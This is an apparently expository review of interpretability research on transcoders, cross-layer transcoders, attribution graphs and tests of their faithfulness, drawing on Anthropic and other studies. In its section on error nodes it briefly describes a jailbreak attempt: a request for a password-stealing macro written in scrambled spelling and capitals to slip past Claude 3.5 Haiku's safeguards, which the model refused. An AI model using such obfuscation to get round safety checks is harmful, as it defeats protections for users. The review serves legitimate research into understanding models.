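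The circuit may also reflect transcoders as much as the model. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues accept that the lookup-table account is accurate in some sense but think it misses important structure. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic on them. A transcoder has to break such a transformation into many specific cases, and would need an enormous number of features to cover everything a model can do. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues instead replace an MLP layer with a sparse set of linear transformations. They again found the raw interactions between features through these transformations difficult to interpret, presumably because of interference.

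### Separating real connections from interference

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model through its weights. They write that Anthropic turned to studying one prompt at a time primarily to avoid it. They trained small networks to imitate known connections among features while compressing those features into fewer dimensions, for example 128 features into 16 dimensions. Because they knew the intended connections, they could see what the compression had added.

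They propose two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a learned connection and the ideal one that the model would have without compression. Under the second, a connection is interference if removing it doesn't increase the model's loss. In the more realistic networks, real and interfering connections overlapped in size, so discarding small ones wasn't enough. When the researchers trained two of their simpler networks from different random starting points, the real connections matched and the interference mostly didn't. Comparing models could therefore help distinguish real connections from interference, but both definitions take too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model.

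*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses this toy model to compare several ways of ranking connections that need less computation. Its own method performed best when the researchers kept only the top-ranked connections and measured the loss. At some settings, the reduced network had a lower loss than the complete one because harmful connections had been removed. A different method was better at identifying the connections in the original design, so the best ranking depends on how a researcher defines a "real" connection.

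*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports interference in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. With a transcoder in place of its MLP, the model has about 331 million connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs. One example of interference occurs in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That connection can only make predictions worse, but the model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh it.

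The researchers measured each connection's effectiveness, or how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a sample of connections, they also measured helpfulness, or how much the loss rises when the connection is removed. Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" second, behind "T", which is more common than "E" after "IN". Raw weights aren't always misleading, since a feature for Chinese text had sensible connections at the top of its list without any such sorting.

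Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of connections across the whole model while increasing loss by only 0.01 nats, and 85% while increasing it by less than 0.1. The most effective connections were nearly all helpful. Reading circuits from weights would still be difficult, because about 48% of the sampled connections were helpful on average. Keeping only a fraction of these would leave tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would take about 8 million connections, nearly three times as many as the model has parameters.

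The researchers therefore doubt that a better filter would solve the problem. They think the units are wrong, because a rule such as "tokens that end words lead to tokens that begin words" might be one connection between two groups of tokens but becomes a huge number of connections when every token is separate. Another approach, similar in aim to Dunefsky's abandoned penalty, is to train cross-layer transcoders with most of their connections blocked, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Turner and colleagues caution that sparse circuits can be easy to read and still misrepresent the model, as happened in an experiment with weight-sparse models. Methods that split up a model's parameters directly also aim to separate real mechanisms from interference, but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has yet tested that separation on a model in which the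 interference is known.

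## Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

The MATS team trained a separate transcoder for each MLP layer, so a concept that several layers work on appears as a separate feature in each of their transcoders. A circuit with two real steps can look like a long chain of near-copies. Anthropic's team redesigned the transcoder so that one feature could represent the whole chain, and developed a procedure for tracing a single answer back through such features.

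### Why features repeat across layers

A model may repeat a feature across layers to stop it from fading. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Each layer divides the stream by its overall size before reading it, so what an early layer wrote becomes a smaller and smaller part of the input unless later layers keep amplifying it. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in their 18-layer research model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

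Layers can also compute a feature together. They all add to the same residual stream, so two consecutive layers behave almost like one wide layer, except that the second also receives the first's output. A model with more layers than a computation has steps can therefore split one step between two layers. This is the cross-layer superposition that Chen and Olah had suggested in January 2024, and it is why Chalnev doubted that copying one layer at a time would work.

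Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical example in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* of how repetition complicates a circuit. Two features persist through five layers, and two of the MLPs along the way combine them into a third feature. The circuit a researcher wants has three features, but separate SAEs would find 13: each of the original two five times, and the new one three times. Most of the arrows between these 13 would only show a feature causing itself one layer later.

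### Crosscoders

Their remedy was the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reads from several layers and writes to several layers. With x₁, x₂ and so on for the activations at each layer, the basic version is

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + c)

xₖ ≈ Dₖf + bₖ

Here f is the list of feature strengths, the E matrices are encoders and the D matrices are decoders. Each feature has one strength for the whole model but a different direction in every layer. Directions in different layers therefore belong to the same feature if they are active on the same text, even if they differ.

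Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that much of what the SAEs learned was repeated across layers. However, at large training budgets it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss. The crosscoder's clearest advantage was in describing activity across the whole model, because it represents a shared feature once, while the SAEs repeat it at every layer. For studying circuits, the whole-model description is the more relevant comparison, because each extra copy of a feature adds a node to read.

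Most crosscoder features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions also drifted substantially from layer to layer, so the model was not just carrying them forward unchanged. The researchers point out that gradual fading doesn't prove cross-layer superposition, since a feature that one layer creates and the next amplifies would show a similar pattern.

In the basic crosscoder, a feature's activation can depend on layers that come after some of those it helps reconstruct, which makes causes hard to trace. The team therefore also tried versions in which each feature reads from a single layer, including the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In the note, the team reported only preliminary experiments with the CLT and warned that the causal description such features give probably differs from the model's own.

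### The architecture and loss of a CLT

As in a per-layer transcoder, the encoder compares each feature's direction with the residual stream at that feature's layer. Anthropic replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which leaves a total unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. This removes weak matches without reducing strong ones. With an ordinary ReLU, a feature can have a threshold only through a negative bias, which also lowers its strength whenever it is active. For example, if the threshold is 3 and the total is 5, the ReLU gives 2 and the JumpReLU gives 5.

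The decoders are the main change. In a model with three MLP layers, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the lists of feature strengths at each layer, and let D₁₂ be the matrix through which layer 1 features help to predict the output of layer 2. Then

MLP output 1 ≈ D₁₁a₁

MLP output 2 ≈ D₁₂a₁ + D₂₂a₂

MLP output 3 ≈ D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

The CLT and the three per-layer transcoders both have three encoders, but the CLT has six decoder matrices, while the per-layer transcoders have only D₁₁, D₂₂ and D₃₃. If layers 2 and 3 merely amplify a Copenhagen feature from layer 1, that feature's decoder vectors in D₁₂ and D₁₃ can reproduce the amplification, so the later layers need no Copenhagen features of their own.

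A CLT covering L layers has L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices. Anthropic's 18-layer model has no MLP in its first block, so its CLT covers 17 layers and has 153 decoder matrices, nine times as many as a set of per-layer transcoders.

The team trains all the layers together, with a loss made of two parts. With y for a real MLP output and ŷ for the CLT's prediction,

reconstruction loss = ‖y₁ − ŷ₁‖² + ‖y₂ − ŷ₂‖² + ‖y₃ − ŷ₃‖² + …

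sparsity loss = λ × the sum, over all features, of tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

In the second formula, a is a feature's strength and ‖d‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. The researchers choose λ and c. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to small inputs and then levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active features, whereas the MATS team's L1 penalty keeps growing with their strength. Multiplying by ‖d‖ prevents training from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking feature strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

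This penalty is also lower when one feature spans several layers than when each layer has its own feature. Suppose four layers each need a contribution of length 1. Four separate features of strength 1 have a total decoder length of 4, while the joined decoder vector of one cross-layer feature has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. If the features are active enough for tanh to level off, the difference is larger, because the four separate features incur four full penalties and the cross-layer feature incurs only one. The crosscoder experiments had used the sum of the separate lengths, which is 4 in both cases. Lindsey and colleagues had noted that the joined version gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of features active across the whole model.

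Common sparsity penalties can reward a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for representing a computation in one step, whether or not the model computes it that way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known circuit, these penalties can push a CLT to rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

### Replacing the MLPs

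To build the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model but replace each MLP's output with the sum of what the features of that layer and earlier layers write there. They compute the strengths of each layer's features from the input to its MLP. The attention layers work as usual. Errors can build up because the CLT was trained on the original model's activations but now receives activations altered by its own earlier errors.

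The largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were random short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books. To leave out "boring" tokens, the team kept only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Since the original was right on all of these prompts, the replacement was right on about half. It would presumably do better on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. The 50% figure can't be compared directly with the MATS team's result for GPT-2 small, which was a rise in average loss over unselected text.

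The same CLT had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, the largest CLT had an error of 21.7% even with 235 active features.

### From one prompt to a graph

A replacement that fails on half of the harder tokens doesn't reliably show why the original gave a particular answer, so Anthropic corrects the replacement for one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use the example "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

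Like the MATS team, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their original values for the prompt. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the CLT's prediction. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's output on this prompt exactly. Even a poor CLT would give an exact match, but with large error terms, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

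The attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. For outputs, the team includes the most probable tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. In this example, the model gives "DAG" a probability of 0.992, so the graph has only one output node.

The links are contributions of the kind that the MATS team calculates, adapted to features with several decoder vectors. In the three-layer example, suppose feature i is in layer 1 and feature j is in layer 3 at the same token position. Feature i's direct contribution is

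aᵢ × (dᵢ₁ + dᵢ₂) · eⱼ

where dᵢ₁ and dᵢ₂ are the vectors that feature i writes at layers 1 and 2. The vector it writes at layer 3 doesn't count, because feature j reads the stream before that layer's MLP adds its output.

Anthropic then adds the contributions that travel through attention heads. The researchers start from feature j's encoder vector and work backwards through the model, holding everything nonlinear constant. One backward pass gives the direction that would excite feature j at every earlier layer and position. This pass includes all the heads, so the researchers don't have to list the routes. They then compare those directions with the decoder vectors of the active features, which gives every link into feature j at once. The computation needed to build the graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

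In the acronym graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" excite features that promote "D", "A" and "G" in the right places. These excite features for "DA" and "DAG", which promote the output. Other features represent that the model is writing an acronym that already has its N. Cross-layer links can span many layers. For example, the two largest inputs to one late "DA" feature are a "digital" feature and an "analyses" feature, both in layer 1. The third largest is an error term from layer 12, so even this clear example depends partly on computation that the CLT did not capture.

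The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

### Pruning the graph

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can have millions of links between them. The team prunes the graph according to each node's influence on the output. To calculate this influence, it takes the absolute value of every link's weight and rescales the weights of the links into each node to add up to 1. A path's influence is the product of its links' weights, and a node's influence is the sum over all paths from it to the output.

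Suppose the output receives +3 from feature B and −1 from feature C. After rescaling, B's share is 0.75 and C's is 0.25. B receives equal amounts from a token and an error term, and C receives all its input from the same token. The token's influence is then

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

and the error term's is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. For a full graph, the team arranges the rescaled links in a matrix A and computes the sum over paths of every length in one step:

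A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the links that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links, and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. They also report results at several thresholds for another acronym prompt. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens still in the graph.

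| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Because the score adds up all paths, it can preserve a feature that acts through many weak paths, which the MATS team's greedy search might drop one by one. Like that search, it may still remove large inputs that nearly cancel. Because it uses absolute values, it can also be high for a feature whose positive and negative effects on the output cancel out.

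Even after pruning, graphs for longer prompts often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers make them readable by grouping features with similar roles by hand. For example, three features in the acronym graph respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but they can be grouped because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. The team tried to automate this grouping but found no method that worked well enough, so the simplified diagrams in Anthropic's papers depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

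### Comparison with per-layer transcoders

Anthropic also trained per-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model, which isolates the effect of the cross-layer design. With the same total number of features, the CLT matched the original model's top token more often than the per-layer transcoders did, and it did better on reconstruction, sparsity and automated tests of interpretability. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. The team removed the weak activations to try to make the baseline fair, since a neuron's strong activations are easier to interpret.

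The graphs differed most. The team measured the average number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output, and computed two scores for how much of the graph the features explain. Completeness gives credit for each step that the features account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to tokens, without starting at an error term, so it was 0.625 in the example above. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the differences with individual prompts:

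| Measure | Prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | An analogy about capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | A sentence ending in "telephone" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | The same sentence | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The averages over their test prompts support the same conclusion. Moving from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change in method, while adding features gave large but diminishing gains.

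The nearly equal completeness scores suggest that the CLT's advantage comes mostly from having fewer steps. If about a fifth of the input at each step comes from errors, the losses multiply along the path. A completeness of 0.80 over 2.3 steps leaves 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60, and 0.78 over 3.7 steps leaves about 0.40, both close to the actual replacement scores. The calculation is rough, and the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it implies that the higher replacement score is meaningful only to the extent that the shorter paths are.

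Shorter paths are an improvement if the CLT has merged true duplicates, but misleading if it has skipped steps that the model takes. In the graph from per-layer transcoders for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model has these interactions, the CLT is unfaithful to its mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also presents preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

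Comparing a CLT with per-layer transcoders that have the same number of features favours the CLT, because each of its features has many more decoder weights. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. A CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each one requires. The researchers conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently, but they expect per-layer transcoders to give interesting results for groups that find them easier to build. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme used per-layer transcoders in the first release of their public library for making attribution graphs, and added CLTs later.

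### A two-step answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then its capital, or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

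The graph indicated that the model reached "Austin" by two routes at once. In one, features for Dallas excited features for Texas, and the word "capital" excited features that promote the name of a capital. These two groups of features together promoted "Austin". The other route was a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

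They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is more convincing than the suppression tests because damaging a circuit can change an answer in many ways, but here they could predict the new answer from the graph. If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features should not have made it answer "Sacramento".

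The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they had less room to fit the labels to the results. But they chose to present a successful example. Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Changes to the MATS method

Both groups replace MLP layers with sparse features, hold attention and normalisation constant, and use the same basic formula for contributions. They differ in which layers a feature can write to and in how they build and prune the graph.

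| Part of the method | MATS team | Anthropic | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Writes to one MLP output | Writes to that layer's output and all later ones | Fewer duplicates and shorter paths, but a greater risk of skipping real steps |
| Activation and penalty | ReLU and L1 | JumpReLU and tanh | Modestly better balance of accuracy and sparsity than the alternatives Anthropic tried |
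| Starting point | A feature the researcher chooses | The model's likely next tokens | The graph explains an answer directly |
| Attention heads | A separate contribution for each head | One link that adds up all heads | Fewer links, but no record of which head carried the information |
| Pruning | The strongest individual paths | Total influence over all paths | Many weak paths can count together |
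| Errors | Combined with constants and omitted paths | A separate node for each layer and position | The graph shows where the features fail to explain the model |

Anthropic tested several of these changes. It compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders using the same graphs and scores, and compared JumpReLU and tanh with other activations and penalties. It also removed features one at a time on 20 prompts, and found that a feature's total influence, the score used for pruning, predicted the effect on the model's output better than the feature's strength or its direct link to the output. Anthropic reports no comparison with the MATS team's greedy search, so the case for preferring the new pruning method depends on the reasoning above.

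Anthropic's combined links have the drawback of hiding which attention head information passed through. The greater-than study in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* relied on knowing that information passed through one particular head.

Neither method explains why a head attends where it does, which for some prompts is the only thing that needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Their graph links features for the first "Sally" directly to features that promote the same word, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt". The Fudan group had already traced this kind of lookup in its "WebM" example by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. For a multiple-choice question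 about the end of the Second World War, Anthropic's graphs similarly show the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

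## Tests of whether the replacement computes as the model does

Even when training or added error terms make a replacement's outputs match the original model's, the replacement may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it computes its outputs in the same way as the original. They test for this by making the same change inside both models and comparing the effects.

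### How a sparse copy can learn the wrong mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small case in which a transcoder goes wrong. The layer to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU units per number are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs made up mostly of zeros, it found the unit that handles positive numbers and the unit that handles negative ones. He then made about 5% of the training data a single fixed input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, that recognised this input and wrote out the whole answer.

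The sparsity penalty causes this, because on the repeated input the correct mechanism needs three active features, while the datapoint feature is enough by itself. Olah found that the result depended on the product of how often the input repeats and how strongly training favours sparsity.

To illustrate the harm with invented numbers, suppose the datapoint feature's strength is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), it writes that strength to the first three outputs, and no other feature is active.

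| First three inputs | Real layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.7, 1, 1 | 0.7, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |

The transcoder's output is exactly right on the input it memorised but wrong on nearby inputs. Someone reading its features would also conclude that the layer had memorised this combination of numbers, when the layer processes each number separately.

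Olah argues that SAEs don't have this risk, because an SAE describes what a model's activations contain, and a description can be awkward without being false. A transcoder is also meant to describe how the layer computes, and he writes that he underappreciated how large a change this was. He sees a limit on how far a transcoder's computation can differ from the model's, because it replaces one step at a time and has to match the model's real activations after each. That limit is weaker for a CLT, in which one feature can replace steps in several layers.

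Olah's proposed repair uses the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On the repeated input, each of the real layer's outputs depends only on its own input, while each of the datapoint feature's outputs depends on all three. He added a penalty for the difference between the layer's Jacobian and the replacement's, which he could estimate with little computation using random directions. With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, though the features for the three numbers were slightly distorted.

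It's unclear how well this would work on a language model. A transcoder can keep the penalty low by using features that have large weights but barely activate. Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian will include small side effects from those other features, which a good explanation should leave out.

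### Perturbing the model and its replacement

Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations of their 18-layer model and of its local replacement at one token position, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, the error can't fall below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the size of the predicted change. So at this distance the replacement got the size roughly right, and most of the error was in the direction.

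The errors then compounded from layer to layer. The predicted direction got gradually worse, while the predicted size could go badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. The team suspects that the size errors come from holding the normalisation divisors constant. The direction also seemed to get slightly worse as CLTs grew. Yet larger CLTs did better on reconstruction and on automated tests of interpretability, so improving those scores doesn't guarantee a more faithful replacement.

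Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs on direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but it grew slightly faster over later layers in the largest transcoders. By this test, neither design is clearly more faithful.

The team also checked individual links by removing each feature in the graph in turn, on 20 prompts, and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence implied by the graph and the effect in the real model was 0.72. Part of this agreement is nearly automatic. If the graph indicates that feature A excites B and B excites C, then suppressing A with attention held fixed will lower B almost by definition, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the link. Only the effect on C tests the graph, as Ameisen and colleagues point out.

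These results look worse than the case studies, in which swapping Texas features for California ones changed "Austin" to "Sacramento". The case studies were an easier test because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original strength. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature that promotes "A" as the second letter hardly affected the answer, and an effect appeared only at five times that strength. The team thinks such experiments capture real mechanisms incompletely. Another possibility is that the graph overstates what some features do, and a large enough change to them would alter the answer anyway.

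Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the transcoder responds to very small input changes as the MLP layer does by comparing their Jacobians, as Olah had suggested. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The features that copy single neurons scored about as well alone as the whole transcoder did, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. In transcoders trained with TopK, many of these remaining features had stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48.

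This is the most worrying result for per-layer transcoders, because the main reason to train one is to find features that don't copy neurons. Olah's point about superposition makes it slightly less worrying, since a good transcoder needn't match the Jacobian fully, but 0.05 is very low. The test also doesn't cover larger interventions.

The features that copy neurons, at least, seem to correspond to mechanisms the model uses. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that copied these neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing the contributions of other features that wrote to the same part of the layer's output had no strong effect.

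### Error nodes and missing features

A graph can also fail by leaving part of the computation unexplained. Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for a macro that finds and steals passwords, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters to get past the model's safeguards. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses anyway. The graph contains refusal features at the start of the model's reply, but almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal. This didn't surprise them, because the text is unlike most of the CLT's training data. The method is therefore likely to be weakest on unusual prompts, which are often the ones safety researchers care about most.

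Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. To explain why the model makes up an answer about somebody, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but a graph of active features doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The comparison worked because they already suspected what was missing. They have no general way to find which of the tens of millions of inactive features matter.

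### What frozen attention hides

The graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt didn't explain why the model attended to "Sally". Earlier research on small attention-only models had explained how such models find the right name, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that one could see their graph as a step backwards. They found that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

For the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, the researchers had to look further by hand. They found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial to the answer. They couldn't determine whether the model attends to the marked option and copies its letter, or tags each letter and its year as belonging together and then uses the tag to find the letter.

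The perturbation tests have the same limitation. They hold attention fixed in both the original model and the replacement, so they can't detect changes in attention that a perturbation would have caused. The 0.8 similarity therefore measures faithfulness only with attention held fixed.

One remedy is to replace attention layers too, which Anthropic had begun to try by January 2024. When a reader asked the MATS team about this that spring, Dunefsky replied that he believed another MATS group was working on it. A commenter then pointed to the gated attention block, a design developed with Mathwin and Akar, and described it as a kind of transcoder for attention.

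*Circuit Tracing* suggests keeping the model's own attention heads and dividing their attention scores among pairs of features, as the Fudan group had done. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Several heads may also perform one function together, so explaining a single head could mislead. Anthropic followed this up in July 2025 with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

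### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

The toy model in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a CLT can skip a step. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer computes whether both are true.

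A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four features each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the first layer's output and the final answer. Four others handled the cases in which one of the XORs is false. The CLT therefore implies that the answer is computed directly from the inputs, but removing the second-layer neuron from the real network destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders also had no reconstruction errors, and they kept both steps because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

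The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut by favoring features that span several layers. If CLTs take the shortcut in language models, they should rely heavily on early features. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while their per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the CLT's predicted token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily with depth.

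The two designs can also suggest different explanations of the same behaviour. The researchers studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, one group of features promoted words about selling and another promoted present-tense verbs. The verb features weren't specific to the licence, since they were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 comparison prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph, where the prediction looked like pure memorisation.

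One reader objected that the case study might show only that this particular CLT had missed a feature. The researchers answered that their theory predicts such omissions. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions, and wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives wrong outputs. The researchers thought this was worth testing, but replied that two different procedures for multiplication can give the same answer on every input. The reader's standard is more practical for predicting a model's behaviour, but the researchers' standard matters more for finding out whether a model reasoned or remembered.

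The evidence from real models remains indirect. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, and the per-layer transcoders may include a step that the model doesn't compute. CLTs also have an advantage that the toy model leaves out, because a trace through per-layer transcoders breaks if they miss one feature in a chain of near-copies. Tests of outputs don't settle which design computes more like the model. In an image-recognition model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar results for the two designs. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced late layers, and both did worse when they replaced every layer at every position.

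Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of the problem in two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron; the correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers would also resemble no single neuron, so the result is also consistent with faithful connections.

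The simplest proposed fix is to penalize the length of each of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that the penalty would no longer favor writing to many layers. A reader who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Each feature could instead be allowed to write only to the next few layers. This would prevent long jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip a step within its range.

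### Do crosscoder features span layers?

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, raise a related doubt about crosscoders. Researchers had taken the even spread of a crosscoder feature's decoder lengths as a sign that the feature represents something shared among layers. Demou and colleagues instead blanked out one layer of the crosscoder's input at a time and measured how much each feature's strength changed. They summarised the result as

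functional coherence = sum of the changes ÷ largest single change

With eight layers, the score runs from 1, when a feature depends on a single layer, to 8, when it depends on all of them equally. If blanking three layers changed a feature by 80%, 50% and 30%, and blanking the others had no effect, it would score 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2. In Pythia-410M, the average was about 2. The same calculation using decoder lengths gave more than 7, so the lengths had made features appear to depend on many more layers than they did.

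Demou and colleagues then tied each feature's weights together across layers and hid random layers during training. This roughly doubled functional coherence. Features with high coherence tended to respond to ideas, such as US states and cities, while those with low coherence responded to surface patterns, such as digits. By GPT-4o-mini's ratings, the new crosscoder for Pythia-410M had 1,324 meaningful features, compared with 128 in the standard one.

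Something other than spanning more layers may have improved the features, though. Tying the weights without hiding layers left functional coherence at about 2, yet this version classified text best. On Pythia-410M, its average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 74.3, compared with 68.1 when training also hid layers and 47.4 for the standard crosscoder.

A low score also has a milder possible explanation. The residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so a crosscoder can detect a concept from one or two layers even if the concept is present in all eight. The test doesn't transfer directly to CLTs, whose features read from one layer by design, but the caution about decoder lengths still applies. The fact that a CLT feature writes to many layers doesn't show that it represents something those layers compute together.

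### Replacing features with their descriptions

A faithful transcoder helps only if people understand its features. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether written descriptions capture enough of what features do. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M and had a language model write a one-sentence description of each feature. They then replaced the encoder with Llama 3 8B, which read each description along with some text and estimated how active the feature should be.

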